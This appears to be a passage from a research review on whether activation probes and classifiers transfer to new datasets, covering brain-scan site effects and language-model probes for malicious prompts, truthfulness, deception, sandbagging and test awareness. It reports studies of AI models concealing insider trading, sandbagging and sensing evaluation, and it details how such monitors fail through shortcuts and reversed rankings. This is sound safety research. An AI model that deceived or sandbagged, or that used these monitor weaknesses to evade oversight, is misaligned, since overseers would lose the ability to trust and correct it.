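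Rahbar also checked whether pretraining helped on any target, comparing each pretrained network with the untrained one on age, sex and autism diagnosis at five depths, for 30 comparisons in all. On one random split of the data, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. The largest advantage was for diagnosis, with 0.241 against 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and pretraining was still ahead by at least 0.05 in only one comparison, where the scores were 0.153 and 0.094 and the ranges across splits overlapped heavily. The untrained network was ahead by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

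These results come from two pretrained networks of one design. All the networks predicted age, sex and diagnosis weakly, so the search might have missed a real benefit of pretraining. The finding about site is better supported because it held in a second collection of scans and for untrained networks of two other designs.

### Site information and the disease classifier

Even when site is easy to decode, a classifier for another property might not use it. Glocker and colleagues trained random forests to identify a person's sex under several arrangements of their data. They used two methods of aligning the brains, one that preserved differences in brain size, which help identify sex, and one that removed them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

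| Data | Brain size preserved | Brain size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN alone | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| UK Biobank alone | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| Both, with sexes balanced | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6 | 99.0 |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0 | 62.2 |

Site could be decoded almost perfectly in every case. In the balanced data, knowing the site could not help to identify sex, and accuracy in classifying sex was no higher than within a single study. When site and sex coincided, that accuracy rose to 94.6 or 99.0 percent. Whether decodable site information inflates a score therefore depends on how site relates to the label, which a site classifier doesn't measure.

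Balancing the data does not guarantee transfer, though. Each study had almost equal numbers of women and men, so a classifier trained on UK Biobank could not learn to predict sex from site. With brain size removed, it scored only 62.2 percent on Cam-CAN, compared with 77.7 percent for a classifier trained on Cam-CAN. The images differed enough between studies to disrupt what the UK Biobank classifier had learned about sex.

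Removing site information can itself do harm. Rahbar repeatedly trained a linear site classifier on a network's activations and deleted the directions it used, which cut the site score at the last layer from 0.94 to 0.066. Predictions of sex and diagnosis at new sites did not improve significantly. When Rahbar deleted the site directions at all five depths, the network could no longer outline brain structures properly. Its overlap with reference outlines at new sites, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the site directions also carried information about anatomy. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) concludes that current methods can make scans independent of site, but that researchers still need to verify whether the biological information survives.

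A site classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether it is detecting differences between scanners or between people, and the data from the Japanese travellers showed that both can be substantial. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the activations, the site scores kept at least 95 percent of their value. Those three traits are therefore an unlikely explanation, but traits that nobody recorded, such as how much people moved in the scanner, remain possible. Islam and colleagues found that age, sex and diagnosis together identified the site with a balanced accuracy of only 0.22, while the outline of the head alone gave between 0.73 and 0.86. The outline depends on the person as well as on how the site positioned and framed the scan, so a correction that reduced a retrained site classifier to chance on these images would also have to erase differences in head shape.

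## Probes tested on datasets they were not trained on

A classifier can tell which dataset a prompt came from using a model's activations almost as easily as it can tell which scanner produced a brain scan. Fomin trained a linear classifier to name the source of each malicious or harmless prompt from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right for 89 percent of prompts at the final layer and 86 percent at an earlier one. If each dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts, a probe for malicious prompts can therefore classify them by recognizing their dataset.

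A probe could score well on this collection by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, and in another, 95 percent of the prompts are malicious. On the published counts, a rule that ignored what a prompt asks for and scored it by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.97. Giving every prompt the more common label in its source would be right 90 percent of the time.

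### Malicious prompts from a new source

Fomin used logistic regression to compare random five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing on four models. The attacks included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails or tool output). The table gives AUROCs pooled over all test predictions.

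| Model | Random five-fold | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstated performance on a new source by about 8 points for the two larger models and about twice that for the two smaller ones. The four models had similar cross-validation scores but differed by up to 9 points on new sources.

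The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Pooling the leave-one-dataset-out predictions may exaggerate it, because they come from 17 different probes. If one probe's scores all run high, its harmless prompts can outrank another probe's attacks, even if each probe ranks its own test set well. But Fomin chose each model's layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which favours those scores and so may understate the gap.

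Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling. Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the rest of the same dataset with one trained without it. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 79.4 percent on Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, but only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent on SafeGuard. The largest fall, from 94.5 to 69.1 percent, was on Jayavibhav, a mix of prompt injections and ordinary prompts.

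Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising the source gives no hint of the label, and the fall in accuracy when Fomin left the dataset out must have another cause. When trained on that dataset, the probe may have learned differences between attacks and ordinary prompts that are found only there. The people who labelled the dataset may also have used a different standard for what counts as an attack. A threshold that doesn't suit the new prompts could also explain part of the fall. Across the five datasets with a real mixture of classes, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points, so recognising one-class sources doesn't fully explain the gap.

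Overlap between datasets can also hide a gap in performance, as it did for hospitals that shared a type of scanner. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests and lie close together in activation space. The probes caught 71.1 percent of these requests when Fomin left the two datasets out of training one at a time, but only 44.6 percent when Fomin left out both.

A probe's success on a new dataset also depends on the model. The InjecAgent dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Probes trained without it caught 98.9 percent of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B, although the probes for both models had near-perfect scores in cross-validation.

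### The spread between left-out datasets

A probe's average accuracy over left-out datasets gives little idea of how well it will do on the next one. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, extended the test to 29 datasets, again with Llama-3.1-8B, and tried five kinds of probe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets, which they compare with about 0.01 across random folds. The 0.01 appears to be for AUROC and in percentage points, in which case the random folds varied even less.

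Some of this contrast is unavoidable. Each random fold mixes all 29 datasets, so good and bad results average out. In the 22 datasets that contain only one class, accuracy is the share of prompts that score on the correct side of a fixed threshold, and a moderate shift in scores can change that share a lot. On one collection of harmless conversations involving software tools, all five probes had an accuracy below 3 percent because they flagged nearly every conversation.

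But a developer who adds a new source of prompts is also dealing with one dataset, not a mix of several. Even if the 29 datasets were a random sample of the sources a probe will be used on, a standard deviation of 0.27 would leave the average accuracy on future sources uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Hoeffding's formula, with n = 29 datasets, gives a margin of 25 points.

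### Whether the model's answer is correct

Probes for truthfulness are similarly limited when the task changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They used seven question sets: three on general knowledge, one on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on arithmetic. They tested each probe on the other six sets, for a total of 42 transfers in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

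Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere, with biology and arithmetic the most isolated. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh also scored well below probes trained on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues found that the weight vectors of probes for different tasks pointed in largely unrelated directions.

Azizian and colleagues then tried to guarantee that a probe trained on six tasks would approve at most 30 percent of the model's wrong answers on the seventh, which is close to what certification requires. With the ordinary threshold, the probes approved 34 percent on average, and at least 69 percent in the worst fifth of tests. They next used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate is guaranteed for further examples from the same distribution. The average fell to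 25 percent, but in the worst fifth of tests it was still at least 47 percent. The guarantee doesn't cover a new task, because its examples come from a different distribution.

A stricter version, designed for collections of several tasks, brought the average down to 9 percent and kept 80 percent of tests at or below 23 percent, but it approved only 24 percent of the correct answers. A more cautious threshold can therefore protect against errors on a new task, but if the probe ranks answers poorly, the threshold also rejects many correct ones.

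### Deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) reports the most favourable transfer results for deception. Apollo trained a logistic regression probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. It then tested the probe on longer scenarios, such as ones in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The training statements looked nothing like these scenarios, so the result is strong evidence that a probe trained on narrow data can sometimes transfer.

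Apollo Research also ran the probe on ordinary responses unrelated to deception, and it fired far less on them. Apollo Research takes this as a warning that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than text that is actually deceptive. The probe also fired on some honest responses, including confessions of an earlier deception. Another probe, trained on role-play, separated honest from deceptive responses in the test scenarios but did not separate the deceptive responses from the unrelated ones. An AUROC computed only from honest and deceptive responses within a scenario would not reveal this failure.

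The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model and a wider range of lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma-2-9B and ten deception datasets, using responses that Gemma had generated. The transferred probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. For comparison, they also trained a probe on a random 80 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest, which gave AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

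The transferred probe's AUROC varied widely across the datasets in this average. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood, and 0.518 on sandbagging. The lowest was 0.374, on a set from MASK, a benchmark that records what a model states when asked neutrally and then pressures it to say otherwise.

Natarajan and colleagues tried 23 other pairs of instructions for producing the training data, most of them aimed at a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best pair separately for each test dataset raised the average to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results, yet it is still far below the random-split scores. The random-split probes could predict each dataset's labels accurately from the same model's activations, so the transferred probe did not fail because the activations lacked the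 necessary information.

Several of the ten datasets, including the convincing game, come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive replies in six scenarios. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) write that the main finding of Liars' Bench was that detectors failed to generalise across types of lie. They suspected that earlier detectors had learned the wrong features because the lies in their training data were not the model's own. To test this, they collected lies from open models in 12 settings, such as chess puzzles that the model had a reason to fail and conversations that encouraged it to agree with a user's mistake.

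In this Anthropic study, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models from the Gemma-3 family, rather than training linear probes, to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. On the types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. When they trained on half the types and tested on the others, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. This suggests that a more flexible detector and more natural lies do not by themselves solve the transfer problem, but the study did not measure how well probes transfer.

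Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the kind of data used for training, but they failed to transfer between types of deception, with one AUROC as low as 0.147. Kumar found that a poor choice of layer for reading activations did not explain the failure, and that larger models did not solve the problem.

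### What a reversed ranking implies

An independent test in August 2026 examined such low scores more closely. It used three of Apollo Research's datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama and Gemma families. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 transfers in all. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but the average across datasets was 0.468.

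The most consistent failure was from role-play to sandbagging, where the five AUROCs were 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273, meaning the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52, little better than guessing. The five low scores bring the overall average down to 0.468.

A reversed probe is worse than no probe if its operators trust it. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.157, the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow normal distributions of equal width, and the operators set the threshold to flag 5 percent of honest responses. The probe would flag about 0.1 percent of deceptive responses, whereas flagging 5 percent of all responses at random would catch about 5 percent of the deceptive ones. Operators who reviewed the highest-scoring responses first would spend most of their time on honest ones.

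Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but the reversed probe would fail on role-play, so no single sign works for both datasets.

A reversal implies that the probe's direction is related to the labels in the target dataset, but the relation may have nothing to do with deception. As the two-coordinate example showed, an artefact can cause a reversal if its correlation with the label changes sign between datasets. In the sandbagging dataset, an obvious candidate is the source of the questions. They come from two banks, one of general knowledge and one of hazardous subjects, and nearly all the deceptive responses are to the hazardous questions. In a later check on 912 of the responses, a rule based only on which bank a question came from had an AUROC of 0.946.

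This pattern also makes the within-dataset scores for sandbagging less impressive. The scores were between 0.99 and 1.00 on all five models, including the one with 1 billion parameters, but a probe could score nearly as high by recognising hazardous subjects. It could also have helped Apollo Research's probe on its sandbagging test, since a probe that responds to deception-related text might also respond to questions about weapons.

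The choice of tokens also affected the reversal. The original test averaged activations over the whole response. When the researcher trained and tested a probe on only the last four tokens with one of the Llama models, the AUROC for transfer from role-play to sandbagging rose from 0.221 to 0.577. This removed the reversal, but the new probe was still not much use because its AUROC was only slightly above chance (0.5).

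These results provide little evidence about Llama-3.3-70B itself. The larger model wrote all the responses and the smaller models only read them, so the smaller models' activations could not contain an intention of their own to deceive. The sampling errors were small, about 0.01 to 0.02, but they reflect only the chance selection of test responses. An arbitrary direction can have a very low AUROC on a highly structured dataset, as the earlier example of random directions showed. Finding the same reversal in five models makes pure chance a less likely explanation, but all five used the same texts and training labels, so they are not independent confirmations.

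### Perfect transfer between subjects

Transfer can also look perfect for a reason that has little to do with deception. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B on 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The lies came from prompts that asked the model to play a fiction game. Nyoma trained a logistic-regression probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, as did cross-validation within each subject.

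Every lie followed the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may have found a representation of deception that doesn't depend on subject, but a probe that only recognised the opening of the role-play would also have scored 1.000 in all nine cells of the comparison. Nyoma points this out and proposes a stricter test, in which the probe is trained on the role-play prompts and tested on lies from a bluffing game.

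The perfect score shows only that whatever the probe detects doesn't depend on whether the lie is about a capital city or a chemical symbol. Leave-one-dataset-out testing with these three subjects as the datasets would have found no gap, because all three used the same template. It would have had the same weakness as testing a brain-scan classifier at a new hospital that uses the same scanner.

In another of Nyoma's experiments, the test changed both the model and the way of producing lies, and AUROC averaged 0.821. One shared opening is a harder explanation to defend here, which suggests that the template may not account for everything. Honest and deceptive prompts could still differ in other ways that carry over.

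### Why a transfer can fail

There is sometimes direct evidence that a probe failed to transfer because it learned a shortcut, but a failed transfer alone does not prove this. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that uses numerical summaries of a model's text, not its activations. It caught 89 percent of cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2 percent when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

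Lin and colleagues settled the question with a control that contained no lies. They gave the detector honest text from two different models, and it still separated one model's text from the other's accurately, so it had learned which model wrote the text. An activation probe needs a similar control, such as honest responses in both of the dataset's formats or from both of its question banks. Without such a control, a low transfer score shows only that the probe's direction doesn't work on the target dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides some evidence that activation probes use shortcuts too. It found that the directions a probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its source dataset.

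A probe that relies on no shortcut may still fail on a new dataset because the dataset contains a different kind of lie or error. A model can answer wrongly because it cannot recall a date or because it makes an arithmetic mistake, and the two failures may not leave the same trace in its activations. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among tests of factual recall but not from those tests to arithmetic, as expected if the traces differed. But the question formats also differed, so a shortcut could also explain the failure to transfer.

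Some apparent lies may involve no deception for a probe to detect. Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then starred a wrong one. Some models chose it and gave a plausible argument that never mentioned the star. These models may have been concealing their reason, or the part of their processing that produced the explanation may have had no information about why they chose the answer. In the second case, the models made up a reason without hiding anything, and a detector trained on deliberate lies would be right not to flag it.

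Only one transfer between Hopkins and colleagues' settings clearly succeeded. Detectors trained on a setting in which a model falsely denied an ability worked well on chess positions that the model deliberately got wrong. The detectors may have learned something about pretending to lack an ability, a kind of deception common to both settings. Hopkins and colleagues favour a less generous explanation, that the conversations were similar on the surface.

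The datasets may also differ in what counts as a lie. In one role-play scenario, the model speaks for a drug company whose manager wants it to blame a recall on packaging instead of contamination. If the model complies, its reply might be labeled deceptive because it contradicts the facts the model was given, or labeled acting because the prompt assigned the role.

Such disagreements are common enough to matter. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model review their original labels, about 25 percent changed. If the two versions were published as separate datasets, any detector's error rates on them would add up to at least about 25 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving raise a more basic problem in *Did you lie?*. Many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes the successes and failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret.

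Published transfer tests usually change several of these things at once. Apollo Research's role-play data consist of free-form dialogues in which a character has a reason to lie, while its sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers in which the model hides what it knows. The two sets differ in format, subject, kind of deception and arguably in what their labels mean. An AUROC of 0.157 between them is strong evidence that a probe validated on one should not be used to monitor the other, but it does not show whether a developer should rewrite the prompts, collect a wider range of lies or revise the labels.

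## Keeping the task fixed and changing only how it is presented

Researchers who write a probe's test prompts themselves can keep the task fixed and change only how it is presented, much as travelling-subject studies scan the same people on different scanners. Any change in the probe's score must then come from the presentation.

### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Researchers usually train probes for test awareness to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in format as well as in context. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated format from context by collecting prompts for all four combinations of the two. Devbunova trained one probe of Llama-3.1-8B on the usual contrast alone and another on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests. It also includes the two-coordinate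 probe c + 2a from the earlier example.

| Prompts | Usual contrast | All four groups | c + 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in their own format | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| User messages, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| User messages rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 | 91.0 |

The usual probe classified prompts by their format in every group. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone made no difference either, since the probe still classified almost none of the user messages as tests when a language model rewrote them in formal, academic prose without a benchmark layout.

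The c + 2a probe gives nearly the same pattern, and in this case we know the cause. Changing the template moves its average score by 8 units, while changing the concept moves it by 2. A transfer test on the swapped dataset would show only that accuracy had fallen to 9 percent. Testing every combination of template and concept measures each effect separately, so the developer knows what to fix.

The probe trained on all four groups could not use format, because format no longer predicted the label. It classified 92.8 percent of the rewritten user messages correctly, a large improvement. This does not establish that the probe detects evaluation context, because Devbunova tested it on a random 20 percent of the same four groups, and each group had its own source. The probe could have learned to tell dialogue-benchmark lines from chat messages, and machine-written multiple-choice questions from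 human-written ones. Both probes classified 0 percent of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests.

The labels are also debatable. An opening line from a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a model may have no basis for treating it as one. A user's request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test. If a probe is meant to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test, the usual probe's answers in these two groups might be right. They are clearly errors only if the probe is meant to detect where a prompt came from.

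Researchers can use the same kind of crossing with truth probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends making the symbol that a model outputs, such as A or B, independent of the true answer. Otherwise a probe can learn which letter the model is about to write.

### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and accuracy on a random split was above 98 percent. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each harmful request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless rewrites into different sentence patterns. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes whose ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection.

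| Model and source of harmful requests | Original data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

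What the probes' low accuracy on the rewrites means depends on which answer counts as correct, and the paper is inconsistent about this. One caption says the probes keep high accuracy on the rewrites, although the numbers beside it are low. If "malicious" were the correct answer, low accuracy would mean that the probes had correctly classified the rewrites as harmless. But Wang and colleagues count "benign" as correct when they discuss the paraphrases, so low accuracy means false alarms. The Llama probe flagged 79.4 percent of the harmless AdvBench rewrites, but only 4.0 percent after paraphrasing. Across all combinations of model and dataset in the study, the probes flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the harmless rewrites.

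On new datasets, the probes made the opposite error and missed harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, where they caught between 0 and 43.4 percent. The same probes correctly classified at least 79 percent of an unseen set of ordinary instructions. The rewrites suggest that lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would also add false alarms, because the probes respond to how a request is phrased. A developer who saw only the transfer results might miss this. When asked directly, the three language models in the table correctly labelled at least 96.5 percent of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests.

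The paraphrasing result is less conclusive than it looks. GPT-4o may have made the rewrites sound more like the harmless training examples, in which case one artefact replaced another. The table also has no scores for paraphrased harmful requests. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the recovery in accuracy would show only that they classify anything in the new style as harmless. Some of the rewrites were probably also odd, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes".

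Another of the study's tests does not depend on GPT-4o. It uses XSTest, a published set that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these safe questions.

### Classifiers that use only the text

An easier check is to compare the probe with a text-only classifier, as the *PRISM* audit did. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which combines the frequencies of words and short phrases in each class. Its accuracy on the same random splits was between 84 and 100 percent, and usually above 95 percent. A probe's 99 percent accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found anything beyond vocabulary. The probe may still be using something else, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every prompt for different reasons.

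*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires this check. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a classifier trained on the prompt text and always guessing the most common label.

Some probes pass this kind of test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict, on three scales, which capabilities a request will require of a model. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the Llama-3.1-8B probes got all three scales right 60.5 percent of the time. Three text-only classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning), did so between 35.9 and 38.6 percent of the time. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a transferred probe for positive or negative sentiment had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for a classifier that counted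 words and word pairs. Counting words falls short on phrases like "not bad".

A probe that outperforms a word-count classifier has information the classifier lacks, but that information could still be layout or word order. The comparison can also be unfair to the probe, because a text classifier trained on the test dataset has learned from that dataset's labels, while a transferred probe has not. In that case, the classifier's score is better used to measure how well the dataset's wording predicts its labels.

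### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

The rewriting experiments compared a few presentations of each prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël compared 36 presentations to test whether the choice of presentation affects conclusions about which models are most aware of being tested.

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as real use, and wrapped every pair of them around byte-identical tasks. For each pair, the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two framings. The model's score is then

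score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

on 400 other prompts, which a published dataset labels as testing or deployment. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the table, the evaluation framing is always the same notice that an oversight team is monitoring the session, and only the deployment framing changes. The correlation is with the logarithm of model size.

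| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the agent framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, but would report the opposite with the private-chat framing. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

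A correlation across four models can easily mislead. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Changing the deployment framing could reverse the sign for every one of the six evaluation framings, but that would happen about 83 percent of the time even if the signs were coin flips. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and recomputed the slope for each framing pair on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which implies about 0.87 for the full set of prompts. So the slopes are not just noise from the choice of scoring prompts, although this check cannot show that other models of the same sizes would give the same slopes.

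In two further model families, with models up to 32 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to +0.999 and from −0.84 to +0.995. In one of these families, 83 percent of the framing pairs gave a positive correlation, so positive and negative correlations are not always about equally common.

Noël also compared the directions themselves, in ten models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

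The figure of 0.9995 is high because the same two paragraphs surround every task, so subtracting the averages largely cancels the tasks and leaves the difference between the paragraphs. Even the direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. Such agreement between halves of a dataset shows that a direction is well measured, but it does not show whether another wording of the same idea would give the same direction.

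Two directions with a cosine of 0.37 can still work similarly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Directions built from the same data with different prompt templates had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they changed behaviour about equally well. In Noël's experiment, the choice of framing did matter, because the ranking of the models changed with it.

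### How much of the score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, measures how much each choice behind a score contributes to the score's variance. *Beyond classical metrics*, a tutorial on the theory by Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), calls the things to be told apart "objects of measurement" and the choices "facets". For Noël, the objects are the models, and the facets are the framings and the scoring prompts, or items.

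A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. The order becomes unreliable when model A scores above model B under one framing and below it under another. This is an interaction between model and framing, and it enters the generalizability coefficient:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_e/kn)

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf is the variance from the model-framing interaction, σ²_mi is the variance from the model-item interaction, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k framings and n blocks of items. A coefficient of 1 means the study would rank the models the same way with fresh framings and items, and a common target is 0.80.

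Differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in Noël's scores, and the coefficient for a single framing was 0.018. With unlimited items and one framing, the coefficient approaches 0.021. The formula then reduces to σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf), so the variance from the interaction between model and framing must be about 47 times the variance between models. With unlimited framings and the existing items, the coefficient approaches 0.541. Even with unlimited items, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 190 framings by this formula, while most studies use one.

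*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the same theory to the preferences that AI models express. It divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction and model variances, and takes a value near 1 to mean that the measurement describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model itself. The corresponding ratio for Noël's framings is 0.98.

These numbers describe how well the score ranks models, and a low coefficient can arise because the models are alike. Averaged over the framings, the four Qwen2.5 models differed by only 0.023, whereas published scores for them differed by 0.102. If all four were equally aware of being tested, the model should account for none of the variance. The score ranked models better in the OLMo-2 family, where the models differed more. There, the model accounted for 13.1 percent of the variance and the coefficient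 was 0.263.

The exact values are also uncertain. Four small models give a poor estimate of the variance between models. Noël designed the framings to cover different kinds of evaluation and use rather than sampling them from what researchers write, so the framing effects could be larger or smaller in practice. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80. The qualitative result is more certain, because the interaction between model and framing exceeded the variance between models in every family.

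Processing choices also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers they counted and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These differences accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other source. Published descriptions of a probe rarely specify such details, so two teams can unknowingly run different tests.

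### Matched pairs and random directions

Matched prompts can also provide evidence for a probe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and differed in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested the directions on real chat messages and on prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

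The topics and lengths of the test prompts could not have shaped these directions, because the pairs were matched on both and came from neither test set. The result therefore counts against the idea that all test-awareness probes merely memorise the format of their training data. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the MASK prompts and the chat messages still differed in topic, style and length. A direction that happens to respond to style could separate them, and the comparison with random directions does not rule this out.

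Noël used a harder control, which kept the matched pairs from an earlier study but randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The resulting directions have no consistent meaning, although they come from the same prompts and procedure. They still reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published scores. Word counts predict the labels of those 400 scoring prompts almost perfectly, so many arbitrary directions can separate the prompts by label to some degree.

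The two controls also combine results differently. One averages AUROCs, so 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.5. Noël measures how far each AUROC is from 0.5, so both count as 0.2, and then takes the best layer. Since Heidari and colleagues also report the best layer, the fairest comparison would be with each random direction's best layer.

Their stronger evidence comes from adding the direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Another language model then rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in one OLMo model and 0.2 in another, and had irregular effects in a fourth model. The direction evidently has some connection to talk of being tested, but it was much weaker as a detector for individual prompts, because its scores hardly predicted which answers would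 mention a test.

The sign was also unreliable. In the largest model, with activations averaged over all tokens, the middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, even though the sign had been set on two other benchmarks.

### When the presentation changes the task

All of these designs assume that the researcher can change the presentation without changing the property. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate text, argues that a wording that changes what is being measured is a different instrument, not another version of the same one. By that standard, some of Noël's framings are arguably different instruments. Being partway through a job as an agent is a different situation from having a friendly private chat, and it might be right for a model to represent the two differently. Part of the disagreement between directions could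 therefore arise because "real use" has several meanings.

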